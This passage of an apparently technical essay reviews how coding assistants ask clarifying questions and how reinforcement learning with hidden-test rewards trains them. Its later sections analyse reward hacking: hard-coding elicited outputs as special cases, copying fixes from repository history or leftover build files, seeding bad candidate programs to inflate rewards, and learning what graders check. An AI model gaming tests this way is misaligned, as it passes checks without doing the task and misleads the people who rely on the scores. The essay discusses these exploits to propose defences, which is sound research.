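Most programming also involves changing existing code. A request to "add caching" covers only what should change, and the rest of the user's intent is in the current code and its tests. Kiro has a separate process for bug fixes. Its *New spec types* describes tests that confirm that the bug exists, that the fix removes it and that other behaviour stays the same. However, Kiro's requirements analysis does not work on bug-fix specifications, according to its *Analyze Requirements*.

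An assistant could use the old program as one of the candidates and ask the user about inputs where the old and new versions give different results. This requires only one new program, but it would produce many questions about intended changes, and it can't reveal behaviour that the user wanted to change but the assistant left alone.

Sampling many versions of a large program also takes a lot of computing time. Suppose an agent takes ten minutes to write a feature, and each test takes 30 seconds because the application has to start with a fresh database. With TiCoder's default numbers, writing 100 versions would take almost 17 hours, and running 50 tests on each would take almost 42 hours. Doing this work in parallel would shorten the wait but not the total computing time.

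### Testing only the ambiguous points

One reply to these obstacles is that a large program doesn't need a test question for every behaviour. *Intent Formalization* proposes tests only for "points of likely ambiguity", where different models or agents would write code that behaves differently. This is a good way to save the user's time, because most behaviour in a typical feature is probably uncontroversial and the Aporia study suggests that people won't read a long list of tests.

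It does less to reduce the work involved, because the assistant still has to find the ambiguous points. The article calls for methods that take less work than comparing many programs and that rank questions by how many bugs they are likely to prevent, but it doesn't provide one.

Aporia has a model list the questions directly, Kiro compares readings of the requirements, and Clarify compares positions for a single rule. All three avoid sampling a hundred versions of the program, but the reports on them don't measure how many important ambiguities they miss compared with that approach. Clarify also depends on a configuration language that Batfish can analyse, so its method is hard to transfer to general-purpose code.

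Likely disagreement is also an imperfect guide to what matters. If every translation of a requirement contains the same misreading, Kiro treats the requirement as clear, just as ClarifyGPT does when all its programs agree. Some disagreements are harmless, while a wrong guess about a rare one might expose private data. An assistant that can ask only a few questions should therefore consider both how likely a wrong guess is and how much damage it would do. Spec Kit tries to do this with its ranking by impact and uncertainty, but the model estimates the impact, and its estimate may leave out consequences that the user knows about.

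## Training with a test-based reward: which kind of question fits

When Spec Kit ranks its questions, a model has to estimate their impact from the request alone. Developers can instead train a model on the consequences of its questions, using reinforcement learning. In this method, the model tries out many responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high score, called the reward. In the simplest version, one training conversation goes like this:

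1. The assistant receives a vague request. A simulated user receives the full description or the reference solution.
2. The assistant asks questions, and the simulated user answers them.
3. The assistant submits a program.
4. The hidden tests run on the program. The assistant earns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

This is a terminal reward, meaning it comes once, at the end. Nobody has to judge the questions, since a good question is one that leads to a program that passes. The drawback is that a single number is the only feedback for every turn. If a conversation with six questions ends in failure, the score doesn't show whether the questions were poor, an answer was misleading or the code had a bug.

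### Learning from hidden tests

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ColBench, a benchmark whose programming tasks follow this pattern closely. Each task asks for a Python function of up to 50 lines. The assistant gets a general description and the function's signature (its name and inputs). A language model simulates the user. It sees the reference code and answers briefly in prose, under instructions not to write code. After at most ten rounds, the assistant must submit its function, and it earns the reward only if the function passes ten hidden tests. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, wrote the functions, descriptions and tests for 10,000 training tasks and 1,000 evaluation tasks.

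The researchers had the smaller Llama-3.1-8B hold 15,000 conversations, with Llama-3.1-70B as the user, and trained on the records. Their method, SWEET-RL, gets around the single score by training a second model, the critic, to rate each turn:

1. Pair two conversations about the same task, one with a higher final reward than the other.
2. Train the critic to give the turns of the better conversation a higher total score. The critic sees the reference code, which the assistant never does.
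3. At each turn, have the assistant write 16 possible replies, and rank them by the critic's scores.
4. Train the assistant to prefer a reply from the top half to one from the bottom half.

If A⁺ and A⁻ are the critic's scores for turns in the better and the worse conversation, step 2 minimises

−log σ(β ΣA⁺ − β ΣA⁻)

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling constant. The training data contain only final rewards, but the critic ends up with a score for every question.

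| ColBench programming tasks | Solved, in percent |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no questions | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with questions | 22.4 |
| Trained to imitate successful conversations | 28.2 |
| Trained on pairs of whole conversations | 34.4 |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4 |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the reference code | 31.2 |
| GPT-4o, with questions | 40.4 |

Without the reference code for its critic, SWEET-RL does worse than the simpler method that compares whole conversations. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from better questions, because the training also covers the turn where the assistant writes its function. The main results don't include a score for the trained model without questions, which would help separate the effect of better questions from that of better code writing.

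*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) combines a test-based reward with other goals. GPT-4o-mini simulates the user and is given the full problem and the conversation so far. To score a reply, the method runs three simulations of up to two further turns each and averages their scores. The score for each simulated conversation is its task score (for code, based on whether the program passes) plus a rating of how interactive the assistant was, minus a penalty for length. For code, the penalty is 0.0005 per token (a word or part of a word), up to a maximum of 1 at 2,000 tokens.

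On BigCodeBench coding problems, Llama-3.1-8B passes 9.3% without training, 11.0% with a prompt that encourages questions, and 14.0% with the best version of the training. The researchers sampled 600 problems and used 500 for training, which seems to leave about 100 for evaluation, so the best version solves about three more problems than the prompt does. Its interactivity rating rises much more, from 22.0 to 40.7. A reward with several parts can therefore increase a lot while the code improves only a little.

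### Training without running the tests

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, considered using test results as the reward but rejected it. Their coding agent takes up to 30 steps to write a fix for a real issue from a software repository, so running it for every set of questions would take too much compute. They also point out that a pass or fail doesn't show why a question helped.

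Their system, CLARITI, instead rewards four properties of the questions. They should ask for information missing from the request, avoid generic or repetitive wording, have an answer in the full version of the issue, and concern the kinds of information that matter most. A language model judges the questions, and the reward is the average of the four scores, but a set of questions that fails an early check receives no reward.

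The last of these scores is indirectly linked to tests. The researchers removed different kinds of information from 700 issue descriptions and checked which omissions best predicted failure. Error messages and similar details received the highest weight (0.340), while the expected behaviour received only 0.105. The ranking is tentative because the confidence intervals overlap.

In the evaluation, GPT-5 plays the user and sees the full issue. A fixed coding agent solves 22.4% of 250 vague issues without any questions, 35.6% with questions from GPT-5 and 36.8% with questions from CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters. CLARITI asks 3.0 questions on average and GPT-5 asks 5.1. With the full issue, the agent solves 41.6%. The paper describes CLARITI's result as 88% of that rate, but the agent reaches more than half of that rate without any questions. CLARITI's questions close 75% of the gap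 between the agent's results with no questions and with the full issue.

In *ClarifyCoder*, Wu, Khaku and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek Coder 7B to imitate clarifying questions, without a reward or a simulated user. They had Google's Gemini make about 10,000 programming problems ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory and write the questions for them. The training data also included ordinary examples of problems and solutions.

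The trained model asks questions on 57% or 64% of the vague problems, depending on the version, up from 24% before training. But the code it writes after clarification passes on only 35.3% or 29.4% of problems, respectively, down from 41.95%. Its accuracy on the original, clear problems hardly changes, so it can still program. A likely reason for the drop after clarification is that the training examples end at the question, so the model isn't trained to turn a reply into code.

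The pass rate drops most on contradictory requests. The trained model asked about 48.8% of them, up from 1.8% for the original model, and its pass rate was 35.9%, down from 67.1%. Training with a terminal reward should discourage such questions, since asking them makes failure more likely.

| | Simulated user in training | Reward | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWEET-RL | Llama-3.1-70B, sees the reference code | 1 if all ten hidden tests pass | 22.4% untrained | 40.4% |
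| CollabLLM | GPT-4o-mini, sees the full problem | Task score, interactivity and length | 11.0% with a prompt | 14.0% |
| CLARITI | None; a judge compares the questions with the full issue | Four properties of the questions | 22.4% without questions | 36.8% |
| ClarifyCoder | None | None; imitates written questions | 41.95% untrained | 35.3% or 29.4% |

The percentages come from different tasks and are comparable only within a row.

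### Has anyone trained a model to propose tests?

All four projects train models to communicate in prose. Fang and colleagues review several trained clarifiers in their paper on CONTRA, and none of those proposes tests either. Their review is short, so a model trained to propose tests may well exist. The network by Huang and colleagues comes close, since it learns to choose informative inputs to give a program, but it doesn't interact with a user about a written request.

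ColBench would need few changes for such an experiment. Each task already has a reference function and hidden tests, so a Python interpreter could judge proposed tests, as in the TiCoder experiments, instead of the language model that plays the user.

Without such an experiment, the rest of this section compares the two forms by reasoning from how the reward works, with indirect evidence as support.

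### Why proposed tests suit this reward

One advantage is that the answers can't contradict the grading, because the reference function passes the hidden tests. The answers also take little compute, since a short function usually runs in a fraction of a second. By contrast, each reply in the ColBench experiment took a call to a model with 70 billion parameters, and the 15,000 conversations could contain up to 150,000 replies.

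The assistant can also run the answered tests on its program before submitting it, which it can't do with an answer in prose. This check is useful because models don't reliably follow a rule they have to infer from examples, as the experiments with paired tests showed. If the program returns a rejected output or fails an approved test, it is wrong on that input, and the assistant can revise it without asking the user anything else.

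The third advantage is feedback on each question. Suppose the assistant has a fixed set of candidate programs, and let p(t) be the share of the remaining candidates that pass the hidden tests after t answers. The reward for question t could then be

r(t) = p(t) − p(t − 1)

If 4 of 16 candidates pass at the start, p(0) is 0.25. A question that removes 8 wrong programs raises the passing share to 0.5, for a reward of 0.25. If all the remaining programs agree on a question, its reward is 0. Over m questions, the rewards add up to p(m) − p(0), so the assistant can't increase its total by splitting one useful question into several small ones.

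This would do part of the critic's job without requiring a trained one. A designer could calculate a similar signal for prose questions, but after every reply a model would have to write new programs or judge which of the old ones fit the reply, and either step would add computation and noise.

If the assistant writes the candidate programs itself, it could deliberately start with bad ones, which lowers p(0), and then get a large reward for removing them. A separate model with fixed behaviour should therefore write the candidates.

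These advantages all depend on tests that run quickly. They hold for single functions, but in a large repository, running the agent and the tests would take too much time and computation, which is the problem that led Vijayvargiya and colleagues to judge the questions instead.

### What prose adds and what it gives away

With a proposed test, the assistant can only ask what happens for a particular input, and it sometimes doesn't know enough to write one. Zhou and colleagues print three conversations about a ColBench task that illustrate this. The task's function uses a list of records to determine whether a government should recognise a tribe. The reference code looks up a field called `ancestry` in each record and requires a value of at least 0.25.

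If an assistant proposed a test with a field called `ancestry_ratio`, the reference function would crash and the answer would be "undefined". The assistant might learn very little by guessing more names, but it could ask in prose what the fields are called. It could also ask for an error message, the kind of information that mattered most in the CLARITI experiment. Proposing a test is a way to ask about expected behaviour, which had one of the lowest weights there. Those weights come from bug reports, though, so the order could be different for new functions.

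The same conversations show how unreliable a simulated user can be when it answers in prose:

- It withholds information. When the SWEET-RL model asked about the required ancestry ratio, the simulated user said several times that it wasn't sure. In the other two conversations, it gave the figure of 25%.
- It gives away parts of the code. It told GPT-4o to look for `recognised_tribe` and `ancestral_certificate`, which are exact names from the reference function.
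- It answers wrongly. GPT-4o asked whether the data included an `ancestry_ratio`, and the simulated user said yes. GPT-4o then used that name, which doesn't exist in the reference code. It also treated the list of records as a single record.

The paper says the trained model answers only once it has collected all the information. But in this example, its final program leaves out the ratio and looks for the wrong field names, so it returns False for inputs where the reference function returns True.

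One task doesn't show how common such errors are, but each affects training. When the simulated user withholds a fact or gets it wrong, a good question can earn a reward of 0. When the simulated user reveals names and constants, the assistant learns to ask for them. Such questions work in training because the simulated user is reading the finished code, but a real user who hasn't written the function may not have chosen any names yet.

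The answer to a proposed test also reveals something about the reference solution, but at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, even with "undefined" as a third option. A two-sentence reply has no comparable limit and could describe the whole function.

### Three choices, two of them tested

Neither form of question can make up for hidden tests that leave out something the user cares about. Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the n highest scores in a list. The request leaves three choices open:

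- Ties: list equal scores separately, or list each score once.
- Short lists: return fewer than n scores, or raise an error.
- Side effects: leave the user's list in its original order, or sort it in place.

Suppose both options for each choice are equally likely and the assistant always follows the answers it gets. The hidden tests check only what the function returns and whether it raises an error, so they cover the first two choices but not the third. The user also cares about the third, because other code relies on the order of the list.

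| Questions asked | Chance of passing the hidden tests | Chance of getting all three right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Ties | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Side effects | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Ties and short lists | 1 | 1/2 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

A question about ties doubles the expected reward, while a question about side effects doesn't increase it. Both questions are equally valuable to the user, since either one doubles the chance of getting the right program. Even if the assistant asked about side effects by proposing a test that checks the list after the call, and running the reference solution gave the correct answer, the question wouldn't increase the reward.

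The benchmark tests for the underscore function have the same kind of gap, since none of them involves a third sequence. Over thousands of tasks, an assistant could learn which kinds of behaviour the tests usually check and stop asking about the rest.

A penalty per question makes this more likely. Any penalty above zero makes the third question lower the total reward, so training discourages it. A high penalty can also discourage useful questions. At a penalty of 0.3 each, asking nothing earns 0.25 on average, one useful question earns 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and both useful questions earn 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Asking both is the best strategy, but an assistant that starts by trying one question at a time earns less than it would by asking nothing, so it may never learn to ask both.

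Partial credit reduces this problem. If each of the two tested choices counts for half of the reward, the assistant gets 0.5 on average with no questions, 0.75 with one and 1 with both. Each useful question then adds 0.25 by itself, so it is worth asking if the penalty for asking is below 0.25. Questions about the side effects still add nothing, and the only remedy is to write hidden tests that check those effects.

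### Hard-coding the answers

Another problem is that an assistant that can ask for outputs can earn the reward by hard-coding them. Suppose its program passes eight of the ten hidden tests and so earns 0. If it has asked for the outputs on the other two inputs, it can add them to the code as special cases and earn 1, even though the function is still wrong on similar, untested inputs. Approve/reject answers allow the same trick when a function returns only True or False.

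Special-casing an input is sometimes legitimate. A user may want a special case for an empty list, but almost never wants one for `[3, 1, 3, 2]`.

The risk doesn't affect TiCoder, which writes no new code after an answer, but it would arise in the ColBench experiment.

There seems to be no direct evidence of models hard-coding a user's answers, but models do exploit other ways to reach the solution. *SWEET-RL* and the other clarification projects don't examine these exploits, but two recent training reports do. In *Maco-RL* (2026), models found fixes in a repository's history and copied finished code from leftover build files. *Avalon-M1* (2026) lists 60 training environments that returned some form of the reference to the model, often through feedback messages. In one group of coding tasks, 519 of 2,698 still had the finished implementation on the repository's main branch. Sessions on those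 tasks scored an average of 0.58, compared with 0.05 on the rest.

A simulated user that runs the reference solution on request gives the assistant a similar, though narrower, source of information. The usual fix is to remove the leak. The *Maco-RL* researchers deleted the copies, and results in *Avalon-M1* now contain only correctness, scores and counts. With proposed tests, the answers can't be removed because the conversation exists to get them.

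The better remedy is to grade the program on new, hidden inputs. After the assistant submits its code, the system generates these inputs, leaves out any that appeared in a question, and runs the reference solution to get the right outputs. A program that implements the general rule still passes, but special cases for the old inputs no longer add to the reward. The system must also discard inputs that make the reference solution crash, unless an error is the intended behaviour.

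This should work against simple lookup tables, but none of the four clarification projects could check this, because none lets the assistant propose tests.

### Guessing what the grader will check

Fresh inputs don't help much if they are predictable. In ColBench, one language model wrote all the hidden tests, and it probably tends to include certain cases, such as an empty list or a list with one element. Without hard-coding anything, an assistant could learn this pattern and use its questions to find out what happens in those cases, even if the user's uncertainty is about something else.

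A penalty per question limits how many guesses about the grader the assistant can make, but it applies equally to sincere questions. If an empty list appears in most test sets, asking about it will be worth the penalty. It would help more to draw the hidden inputs from several sources and to include some on which plausible programs give different outputs.

Evidence is mixed on whether a penalty for asking prevents unnecessary questions. The length penalty in CollabLLM is the closest thing to a penalty per question. On coding tasks, conversations with the version that wrote the best code fell from 1,590 tokens to 1,350. But on general questions about a text, another version, also trained on code, asked for clarification on about 28% of the clear ones, compared with about 10% for the untrained model. The reward for interactivity may have outweighed the penalty.

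CLARITI asks fewer questions than GPT-5 because its reward penalises redundant, generic and unanswerable ones, though it has no explicit penalty for each question asked. Reinforcement learning still doubled the number of questions, from 1.5 after the first stage of training to 3.0. The share of solved issues also rose, from 24.2% to 36.8%, so most of the extra questions were probably worth asking.

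A length penalty would also be a poor measure of the user's effort in answering proposed tests. At CollabLLM's rate, asking whether the 100th prime number is 541 would add a penalty of only about 0.01, because the question is a few tokens long, even though it takes work to check. A 100-token prose question would add 0.05, even if the user could answer it at once. A fairer penalty would depend on how long people take to answer each kind of question.

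### Questions that only a program can answer

The reference solution can return the 100th prime number as easily as the first, so training with it doesn't reward an assistant for choosing easy questions. The assistant may learn to propose long lists, large numbers and inputs that combine several edge cases, because these can separate many programs at once. The benchmark runs with a perfect simulated user have the same weakness, but in training the model also learns to exploit it.

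A possible remedy is to have the simulated user sometimes give a wrong answer or say that it doesn't know, at rates based on studies with people. In the three-choice example, suppose the assistant asks about both tested choices and believes every answer. If 10% of the answers are wrong, its probability of passing the hidden tests is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If 36% are wrong, which is roughly how often people made mistakes with output questions in the Socrates study, the probability is 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41. Training would then favour the form of question that people answer more accurately.

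The simulated user's errors must depend on the difficulty of the question. If it answers every question wrongly 10% of the time, a question about the 100th prime number will seem no harder than one about the first. The simulated user should also repeat its errors where people would repeat theirs. Otherwise, the assistant could learn to ask the same question until the errors cancel out.

Noise also makes proposed tests less attractive, because the answers can now contradict the grading. The assistant then has to learn to doubt answers that conflict with the rest of the conversation, and good questions will sometimes go unrewarded.

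CollabLLM offers some indirect evidence for this approach. Its published prompt for document tasks tells the simulated user to be vague at first, put in little effort and occasionally make mistakes. In a study with 201 people, participants spent 10.4% less time with the trained assistant than with the untrained model. So training with an imperfect simulated user can produce an assistant that works well with people. However, the participants wrote documents, not code, and the study didn't compare the assistant with one trained with a perfect simulated user.

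Another option is to reward questions that the user can answer, as CLARITI does. Without this part of the reward, the share of solved issues fell from 36.8% to 24.4%, almost as low as with no questions. The researchers conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its context with useless text. This may be only part of the explanation, since the share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%. GPT-5 nano had a similar share, 33.9%, and its questions still raised the agent's success to 29.6%.

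CLARITI's definition of answerable wouldn't work for proposed tests. It counts a question as answerable if the full issue contains the answer, but running a reference solution gives an answer to every valid test, however hard the test would be for a person. A designer could instead give the full description to a language model that can't run code and ask it to judge the test. If its answers are often wrong or change between attempts, the test is probably too hard for a user as well. The model would be only a rough substitute for a user, because some calculations are easy for a language model and tedious for a person. The designer would still need people to answer a sample of the questions to check whether the assistant has learned to ask questions they can answer.
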